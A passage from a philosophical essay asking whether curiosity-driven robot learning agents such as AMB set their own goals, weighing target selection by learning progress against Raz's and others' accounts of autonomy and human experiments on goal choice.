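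AMB fits this description for one attempt at a time, since the same push can be a bad attempt at one target and a good one at another. This makes AMB's targets more like goals than a chess computer's moves are. A chess computer also has subgoals, such as attacking a bishop, but it can drop them as soon as they stop helping it win. An AMB agent keeps its target until the attempt ends, even if another object would now offer more progress.

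People can also treat a new and arbitrary outcome as a success. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, found in six experiments that this takes effort. People learned less well when there were more possible goals, and better when they could reduce the goals to a simple rule. Molinaro and Collins propose that a person first holds the goal in working memory and, with practice, forms a simplified rule for judging results automatically. An AMB agent doesn't need to learn how to judge success, because its designers gave it a distance formula that works for every target.

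Targets define success, which is a good reason to call them goals. But as with Elliot and Fryer's definition, this doesn't show that the agent set them, because a target that an engineer typed in would define success too.

### Goals that serve other ends

The third step of the argument holds only if something an agent selects as a means can't also be a goal. But people often adopt goals for the sake of something else. If someone decides to run a marathon to get fit, the marathon is both a means to fitness and a goal, with its own training plan and standard of success.

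Gershman describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall. Some pencils were easy to reach, and others required a jump. Most children told to get a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play a game of getting one tended to jump for the high ones. In a similar test with stickers at the end of a spiral path, all the children told to fetch the stickers ignored the spiral, while most of those told to play walked along it.

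Gershman suggests that playing children choose goals whose results are less predictable and tell them more about their own skills. If he is right, the children choose goals partly to learn, much as an AMB agent does. It would be strange to deny that a child who decided to reach a high pencil had a goal just because she made that decision out of a desire to learn. The third step is therefore false as a general rule, so the argument fails as it stands.

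The marathon runner still differs from an AMB agent. Runners can lose interest in fitness and keep running, or decide that there are better ways to get fit. Gershman also cites a 2015 study by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris, in which people kept pursuing a goal that had been rewarding, even when this made their overall results worse. A goal that someone adopts as a means can thus become partly independent of its original purpose. An AMB agent's targets never become independent in this way, because once practice with an object stops producing progress, the agent selects that object only at random.

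### Picking and choosing

A shopper who wants tomato soup and faces a shelf of identical cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than another. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this picking, and reserve "choosing" for selection in which the person has a reason to prefer one option. They also allow that picking can be rational when comparing the options would take too long, as with a hotel for one night.

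An agent can select without a reason to prefer any option at one level and still choose for a reason at another. The table shows the levels at which each program has something like a reason to prefer what it selects.

| Program | Object or region | Individual target |
|---|---|---|
| RMB | Picks | Picks |
| AMB | Progress, except for one random pick in five | Picks |
| SAGG-RIAC | Progress in 80% of cases | Usually picks |
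| MAGELLAN | No separate step | Predicted progress, except for one random pick in five once training is under way |

AMB has a reason to practise with the stick but no reason to aim for one spot rather than another. Even when it picks the stick, the program draws the object at random and progress only affects the odds, so it has a reason for the odds but not for the result of any particular draw. If the stick's average progress is three times the hand's and nothing else shows any progress, one in four of the draws by progress will still select the hand.

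MAGELLAN, the language-model agent that grows plants and animals, goes further by predicting progress for each goal. It also picks its goals by lottery, but these predictions can give it a reason to prefer growing a carrot to growing a lion.

Picking doesn't rule out setting a goal. Someone who has no reason to prefer either of two marathons can pick one, train for it and be disappointed to miss it. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest that some of our most significant decisions may be cases of picking. But a goal that a person picks becomes their own only through what they do next, such as planning for it and sticking to it. AMB does very little of this after picking a target.

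We can also doubt whether AMB's reason for practising with the stick is really the agent's reason. A cold room explains why the heating came on, but the cold isn't the thermostat's reason for anything. AMB does more than a thermostat, since it estimates progress from its own experience and compares the estimates for different objects. But it can't question whether an estimate is relevant. For example, it records the simulated cat's chance movements towards a target as progress, when a person could dismiss them as luck.

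Why an agent selects a target is also separate from where the question came from. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for agents built on language models. It requires a curious agent to select actions by how much it expects to learn from them, and to meet three other conditions about how it predicts, updates and remembers. A fifth condition, deciding what is worth investigating, applies only to open-ended curiosity. By these criteria, an agent that designs its own experiments in a field people have given it can be fully curious without originating what it investigates. AMB also acts in order to learn, but within a set of objects that its designers supplied.

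### Deciding when

"When" can refer to the length of an attempt or to the period in which the agent concentrates on an object. AMB can't control the length of an attempt, so it can't stop early once it has succeeded or continue when it has nearly succeeded.

AMB has more influence over which objects it concentrates on and for how long, as its shift from the hand to the stick shows. If its progress with the hand picked up, it could give the hand more attempts again. It would then be resuming practice with the hand, but it would be very unlikely to return to exactly the same target, because it draws each one at random from a continuous space.

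Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found something similar in people who could move freely between environments with learnable sequences of events. The more progress participants were making in an environment, the more likely they were to stay. Which environment they chose next depended on how much progress they expected to make there and how new it looked.

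AMB, however, draws an object afresh for every attempt and never decides whether to stay with one or leave it. If the stick has a 60% chance of being selected each time, the agent will stay with it for an average of two and a half attempts before switching, and the chance of ten attempts in a row is about 0.6%. Over thousands of attempts, these draws add up to a period of interest in the stick, but the agent doesn't plan that period or try to keep to it.

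Gershman points out that separating the selection of goals from their pursuit can make an agent persist with a bad goal. People do this too, and he notes that it may help them when many goals compete for attention or rewards are rare. This reasoning resembles Bratman's idea that an intention should resist reconsideration. But AMB persists during an attempt because its timer gives it no chance to reconsider, which is different from having a commitment that resists reconsideration.

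AMB also can't reconsider the selection rule. It can't decide to postpone practising with the stick until it has mastered the hand, or to stop using progress to choose targets after 50,000 attempts. Its control over timing shows that its behaviour responds to what it has learned, but adds almost no commitment.

### Inside or outside the agent

All of this assumes that the selection rule is part of the agent. Colas and colleagues consider Agent57 autotelic because they count the mechanism that selects its mix of rewards as part of the agent. The program's developers presented the same mechanism, performing the same calculations, as a way of shaping rewards from outside.

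Modellers can also move the boundary between agent and environment in the other direction. Gershman notes that hunger seems to belong to the agent, but that modellers can treat it as part of the environment. They could do the same with AMB's progress estimates. The rest of the agent would then receive targets from its surroundings, like a robot that takes orders.

If the difference between setting a goal and receiving one depended only on where someone drew this line, we could learn nothing about the robot from it. To look for a better basis, we can compare two identical robots. Robot A selects its targets with AMB. Robot B receives a copy of A's list of targets over a cable and, given the same random variations, makes the same movements and learns the same things. At first glance, only A seems to select its own goals.

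If B's gripper jams, B will continue with the list even though it can no longer pick up the stick. If A's gripper had jammed, its progress with the stick would have stalled and it would have turned to other objects. Only A's selections depend on what is happening to the robot itself, and that difference is real however anyone describes the robots.

But suppose a computer in the next room reads B's records after every attempt, applies the AMB formula and sends back a target. B's targets now depend on its own progress, just as A's do. The only remaining difference is where the calculation takes place, and that doesn't seem enough to decide whether a robot sets its own goals. If B and the computer count as a single agent, then the answer doesn't depend on the robot's physical boundary.

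Control is a more promising basis, but neither robot has it. B can't stop the computer's owner from replacing its formula, any more than A can stop its engineers from doing so. Nor can either robot inspect its formula, object to it or change it in light of what it learns. If a robot's other abilities could influence its rule for selecting targets, there would be better reason to call the selections its own, wherever the calculation took place. AMB's selections belong to the agent in the weaker sense that they depend on its own history.

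### How people choose from a fixed set

In experiments with people, the selector is undoubtedly part of the agent, but the set of options can still be fixed. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game in which they guessed what four families of monsters liked to eat. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. Another family added an irrelevant feature, and a third required players to combine two features. In the last, the preferences were random, so there was nothing to learn.

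After 15 practice rounds with each family, participants could choose any family in each of 250 rounds. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. Everyone received a dollar regardless of performance.

| Family | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, no goal given |
|---|---:|---:|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
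| One feature plus an irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who had been told to learn spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from two quantities: their recent success rate with a family, and their learning progress, measured as the change in that rate over the last 15 rounds. A model with both predicted choices better than a model with either alone. It was the best model for 71% of the people who had been told to learn and 74% of the others. The average weight on progress was small compared with the variation between people, so many participants probably paid little attention to it.

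People who paid attention to learning progress seem to have benefited. Among those whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. The researchers grouped people after the fact, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, asked 175 students to make potions in a computer game. In each of 144 rounds, a student chose one of six potions, tried a sequence of ingredients, and saw only whether the recipe was right. Ordinary learning progress, which is based on improvement in success, doesn't capture what a student learns from wrong recipes. If there are only 12 possible recipes, a student who has tried three wrong ones shows no improvement but has only nine left to try.

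Molinaro and colleagues call this latent learning progress and measure it by the share of recipes left to try, which falls to zero once the student finds the right one. A model that combined it with past performance accounted for students' choices much better than one that used ordinary progress (the models' average weights across participants were 0.63 and 0.12, respectively). On average, students favoured potions that they hadn't mastered but were close to working out. AMB can't favour targets in this way, because it measures progress only by improvement in its results. The latent measure would also be hard to adapt to a robot arm, whose possible movements don't form a short list.

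Many students kept trying the same potion until they solved it, often working through the recipes in order. This looks much more like commitment than what AMB does, which is to draw a target afresh for every attempt. After solving all the potions, some students alternated between them as if to test their memory. A few kept making potions they had already mastered, which is the opposite of what a progress rule predicts.

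The claim that people and robots follow the same rule is therefore too strong. The formulas also differ. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for counting falls in performance as well as rises, and say that new experiments are needed to distinguish the rival versions of learning progress. AMB's formula also produces its choices by setting the odds for each object, whereas the formulas for people only describe a pattern in what they chose.

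The evidence shows that people who set goals can also select by progress from a short list, so a robot's use of such a rule is no reason to deny that it sets goals. It is also no reason to say that it does. In the monster game, some people had been told to learn, while the others could follow their own interests. The instruction changed how people responded to their success rates, but the average weight on learning progress was nearly the same in both groups, so we could not tell who had set a person's aim from how closely their choices followed progress.

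## Does choosing only from options someone else specified rule out setting one's own goals?

Players in the monster game could choose only among four families that researchers had designed, but unlike an AMB agent, they could also have closed the game and done something else. Where an AMB agent's targets come from might lead someone to deny that it sets goals, even if nothing is wrong with how it selects those targets.

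### Filling in the values

Whoever writes an outcome space decides what the program measures, how it calculates distance and which operators turn measurements into fitness functions. These decisions determine what every possible goal is about. The agent only supplies numbers, like a person filling in the blanks in "Move the ball to (__, __)". That person chooses where the ball should go, but someone else has already decided that the goal is about a ball.

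The best reply is that the engineer defined the range of possible goals without choosing among them, much as the inventor of chess set the rules without choosing the players' moves. Suppose the ball is on a table where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the agent aims for (0.3, −0.7). No engineer wrote that target down or knew whether the arm could push the ball there.

This reply shows that the engineer didn't set this particular goal, but not that the agent did. It may be that no one set it, just as no one chooses the winning numbers in a lottery. The engineer also still determines the family of goals.

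### New instances and new kinds

Counting the targets in a space can't show that it offers more than one kind of thing to do. A table has infinitely many points, so no engineer could have thought of every target on it, but the same is true of a square one centimetre wide. The small square has exactly as many points as a larger square table, because enlarging it matches each of its points with one point on the table. Georg Cantor proved in 1877 that even a space with hundreds of dimensions has no more points than a short line.

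The number of targets also becomes finite in practice if near misses count as hits. If the ball only has to stop within 0.05 of the target, a 20-by-20 grid of targets fits on the table, spaced so that no result hits two of them. That gives the agent at least 400 clearly different goals, but they all concern where the ball stops.

A new kind of goal has to rank attempts in a way that no existing goal does. In a fixed outcome space, every fitness function depends on the attempt $\tau$ only through its outcome $o_\tau$. If two attempts have the same outcome, every goal $g$ therefore gives them the same score:

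$$o_{\tau_1} = o_{\tau_2} \;\Rightarrow\; f_g(\tau_1) = f_g(\tau_2) \quad \text{for every } g.$$

Suppose the ball rolls straight to (0.3, −0.7) in one attempt and bounces off a wall on its way there in another. Both attempts score the same on all of the agent's infinitely many goals. Only the second achieves the goal of bouncing the ball off a wall, so that is a new kind of goal, and the agent could draw targets forever without choosing it.

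A new kind of goal also doesn't always require a new measurement. "Get the ball as far from the middle of the table as possible" uses the same two coordinates, but all four corners tie for best, which can't happen when the goal is to reach a single target point. To adopt this goal, the agent would need a different fitness function.

However, filling in values can change what a goal is about. For the wheeled robot with adjustable weights, changing two numbers turns a goal about moving a ball into one about avoiding walls. A novelist also fills in values, in a sense, by choosing letters from an alphabet that others devised. So the comparison with a form goes too far if it implies that people who work in a fixed format contribute nothing important. The format matters because of what it can express. Letters can express almost any goal a person might have, while two coordinates and a distance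 formula can express only goals about a position.

An AMB agent constantly produces new goals, but never a new kind of goal. This rules out goal-setting only if setting a goal requires inventing its kind, which seems too strict. Someone who decides to run ten kilometres in under 50 minutes has set a goal, even though they didn't invent the idea of running a distance within a set time.

### Raz on having enough options

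Joseph Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) supports this point about the runner. For Raz, autonomous people partly shape their own lives. *The Place of Autonomy in Joseph Raz's Liberal perfectionism* (Holtzapffel, 2020) explains that this requires the mental abilities to form and pursue goals, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. People don't need to have created the options themselves.

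According to Floyd's *Raz on practical reason and political morality* (2016), Raz thinks most valuable pursuits depend on a social practice, so nobody can pursue medicine in a society that doesn't practise it. A person who decides to become a doctor adopts a goal whose content comes largely from other people. If choosing from ready-made options ruled out setting one's own goals, hardly anyone would ever have set a career goal.

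*Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025) summarises two imaginary cases that Raz uses to show when a range of options is inadequate. In one, a man is stuck in a pit for life. He has what he needs to survive, but his only choices are trivial and short-term, such as whether to scratch the left or right side of his nose. In the other, a fierce animal hunts a woman on a desert island. Staying alive takes all her strength and intelligence, so survival is her only goal.

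The man has infinitely many options, since he could scratch any point on his nose. But Raz also requires variety, including in how far ahead the options reach. According to Holtzapffel, people need short-term options, long-term options and some in between. Someone so poor that they have to live from day to day lacks this mix.

Raz also suggests a more general test, which Wall discusses in *Autonomy and Options*. A person's options should allow activities that together "exercise all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise". These include the drives to move around, stimulate the senses, engage the imagination and affections, and occupy the mind. A person must also be able to decline to develop any of these capacities.

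The physical tool-using robot, with its 310-dimensional outcome space, does badly by these standards. The number of dimensions is a poor measure of variety, because a designer can increase it just by recording the same objects at more moments. The robot can affect seven objects, so its options have some variety. But each goal concerns one object and expires at the end of the attempt, so the robot has no long-term options.

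The robot can't decline to practise with an object either. Its random picks alone give each object, including the button the robot can't reach, an average of about 270 attempts in a full run. In this respect it has less freedom than the man in the pit, who can choose to leave his nose alone.

It isn't clear, though, how to apply a test based on human drives to a robot. If a robot's only drive is to make progress and its only capacities are arm movements, even a narrow outcome space might exercise most of those capacities. Wall also doubts the test for people. He argues that an Old Order Amish community could pass the test as it stands, although he doesn't think such a community supports autonomy. He also objects that the test considers only the drives all humans share and ignores what a particular person is like.

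Wall also raises a problem for another proposal, to give everyone the same set of basic options, such as a choice of occupation. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs the option of continuing to farm, even if he has many others. An AMB agent has no long-term projects to continue, so no option matters to it in this way.

Who specified the options can also matter, because of Raz's third condition, independence. A parent may offer a child milk in a red cup or a blue cup so that the child won't ask for juice. The child chooses the cup, but the parent has used that choice to get the child to drink milk. The designers of the tool-using robot also chose the objects for a purpose, to study how it learns to use tools. But the parent was getting around wishes the child already had. The robot had no wishes before its designers built it, so it is hard to say that they subjected its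 will to theirs.

Someone with an inadequate range of options can still set goals. Raz is concerned with whether people lead autonomous lives. The hunted woman doesn't, but if she decides to reach the cliffs before dark, she has set herself a goal. The man in the pit also sets a goal, though a trivial one, when he decides to scratch the left side of his nose.

Susan Brison's account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, fits the robot's situation better because it concerns individual choices. On this account, a choice is autonomous only if the person has a wide enough range of significant options at the time. But options must be significant to someone. Unlike the man in the pit, who can find his options trivial, an AMB agent may not find anything trivial or important.

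Raz's theory faces the same difficulty because it assumes a chooser who has reasons. As Floyd explains, reasons usually rule out some options and leave several reasonable ones, and a person's desires and existing goals then help them choose. Once someone adopts a goal, it gives them further reasons, which grow stronger as the person puts time and effort into it. Raz thought it would be unintelligible for someone to want to paint potatoes green for no further reason. An agent that aims for (0.3, −0.7) because a random draw produced those numbers seems very similar to that person.

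Raz's account shows that ready-made options needn't stop a person from setting goals. But it can't show that a robot with such options sets any, because people disagree about whether a goal exploration agent has reasons.

### What the agent can't do

A fixed outcome space prevents the agent from doing several things that people can at least sometimes do. Some of these limits do more than others to weaken the claim that the agent sets goals.

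The agent can't aim for anything its outcome vector leaves out. This limits which goals it can set, but doesn't show that it sets none. Someone blind from birth can't aim to match colours by sight, but can set many other goals. But people can learn that they are missing something and look for a way to detect it, as the chemists did when they began to control the temperature of their droplets. The agent can't do this, so the limit is permanent unless someone rewrites the program.

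The four-legged robot also can't change what counts as close to a target, for example by deciding that its heading matters more than its position. This affects every goal the robot has, because it supplies only the target and not the fitness function that measures closeness. Still, an archer in a competition can't change the width of the rings, and we wouldn't deny for that reason that she set herself the goal of hitting the gold. The designer and the robot therefore share responsibility for the goal, but that doesn't settle whether the robot's share is large enough to count as setting its own goal.

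The agent also can't reject the whole space by concluding that ball positions are a waste of time. This seems the most serious of the inabilities, but an example John Locke gave in 1689 makes it less decisive. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up and is happy to stay. Locke thought he stays willingly, even though he can't leave.

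Wall gives an opposing case, in which a person weighs what seem to be several options, chooses the best and then discovers that it was the only one available. Wall thinks this person would conclude that the choice had lacked something important. Both cases are plausible, because a choice can express what someone wants without giving them control over what happens.

But Locke's man wants to stay, while an AMB agent has no attitude towards its outcome space. If an engineer added a command that let the agent shut down the space, but gave it no way to judge whether to use it, the agent could leave but would be no closer to setting its own goals. Its inability to evaluate the space is therefore a bigger obstacle to setting its own goals than its inability to leave.

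Finally, the agent can't decide to stop having goals. Péré and colleagues describe agents that mix goal exploration with random movements, so they sometimes act without a target, but the program determines at random when this happens. This doesn't rule out setting goals either. A person who has to work to pay the rent can't avoid having some goal about work, but can still set the goal of becoming an electrician. Needing to pay the rent doesn't explain why they chose that particular goal.

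Humans also start with inherited dispositions, but they can examine and revise some of them, which a goal-exploring agent can't do with a fixed outcome space.

### How the developers describe it

The developers of these agents have described them both as generating their own goals and as limited in autonomy by engineered goal spaces. In 2018, Péré and colleagues wrote that earlier systems sampled "self-generated goals" in an engineered feature space, and that this limited the agents' autonomy. The 2022 paper on AMB, which shares Forestier and Oudeyer as authors with the 2018 paper, describes autotelic learning as "the self-generation, self-selection, self-ordering and self-experimentation of learning goals". It lists self-generation of goals as the first principle of the architecture, although the agents in its experiments used handcrafted goal spaces.

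Describing an agent's goals as self-generated doesn't contradict describing its autonomy as limited. Péré and colleagues apply both descriptions to the same agents in one sentence. But if both are true, "self-generated" means only that the program produces the particular targets.

Forestier and colleagues compare their agents with children, whom they describe as choosing from a potentially open-ended space of goals "they can imagine". They point out that no engineer imposes a single target goal on a child. Nobody gives an AMB agent a single target either, but it is less like a child in what it can imagine, because its designers decided in advance what it could represent.

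An engineered goal space might limit an agent's autonomy because somebody else wrote it, or because the agent can't change it. Péré and colleagues propose learning the space from pictures, so that somebody else no longer fully specifies it. But in their experiments, the agent's representation stayed frozen once exploration began, so the agent still couldn't change the space.

One agent might learn its own outcome space but be unable to revise it, while another might start with an engineered space and gradually revise it. The second agent seems more like a person, who also starts with other people's categories and later questions some of them. If so, being able to revise a space matters more for setting one's own goals than having produced the first version.

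### Three positions

The most generous position is that selecting a target is enough to set a goal, provided the target then guides the agent's behaviour and defines success. This fits how we talk about people, who often set goals by choosing from a race calendar or course catalogue. According to *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Marina Oshana describes an autonomous person as able to set goals "among a range of feasible options".

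However, Oshana also sets requirements for the person's desires and values, including that they developed without coercion. Without requirements of this kind, some very simple systems would count as setting their own goals. A driverless car that drew a random address from a map and drove there would qualify, and so would RMB, which also selects at random. Someone who rejects the requirements can accept these examples, but must then concede that setting a goal can be a small achievement and is little evidence that an agent is autonomous.

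Another position is that selecting a target is goal-setting to a degree. A goal includes what it is about, how to measure success and the particular target, and an agent can contribute to some of these without contributing to all. This explains why it seems wrong to treat an AMB agent either like a robot that receives every target from an engineer or like the engineer. It also fits the statement by Péré and colleagues that engineered spaces limit autonomy, since an agent with limited autonomy still has some.

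People who think goal-setting is a matter of degree need to explain how to measure the degree. MAGELLAN chooses more selectively within goals that its designers defined, while HOLMES draws its targets at random but develops new goal spaces as it explores. There is no obvious way to decide which does more to set its own goals. Wall points out a similar problem with human options, where we would have to weigh their number against their variety. The position also needs a lower limit. Without one, any program that makes a random draw would count as setting goals to some slight degree, which would make the claim almost uninformative.

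The strictest position is that selecting a target is not goal-setting at all. The best argument for it is that setting a goal includes deciding what counts as success, and an agent with a fixed outcome space never decides this because its designers already determined which differences between attempts could matter. On this view, aiming for (0.3, −0.7) instead of (0.4, −0.7) is more like adjusting a setting than deciding what to do.

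Defenders of the strict position have trouble accounting for people who choose within fixed rules. A high jumper who sets herself the goal of clearing 1.80 metres didn't invent the bar or decide what counts as clearing it. Like the robot, she has only filled in a number. If a fixed set of options is enough to rule out goal-setting, she hasn't set a goal, which is hard to believe. If she has set one, defenders of the strict position must explain how she differs from the robot. They could point out that she has reasons for jumping, or that she could decide the sport isn't worth her time. Those are good answers, but they concern her abilities as a chooser, which she would have even if someone else had specified all her options.
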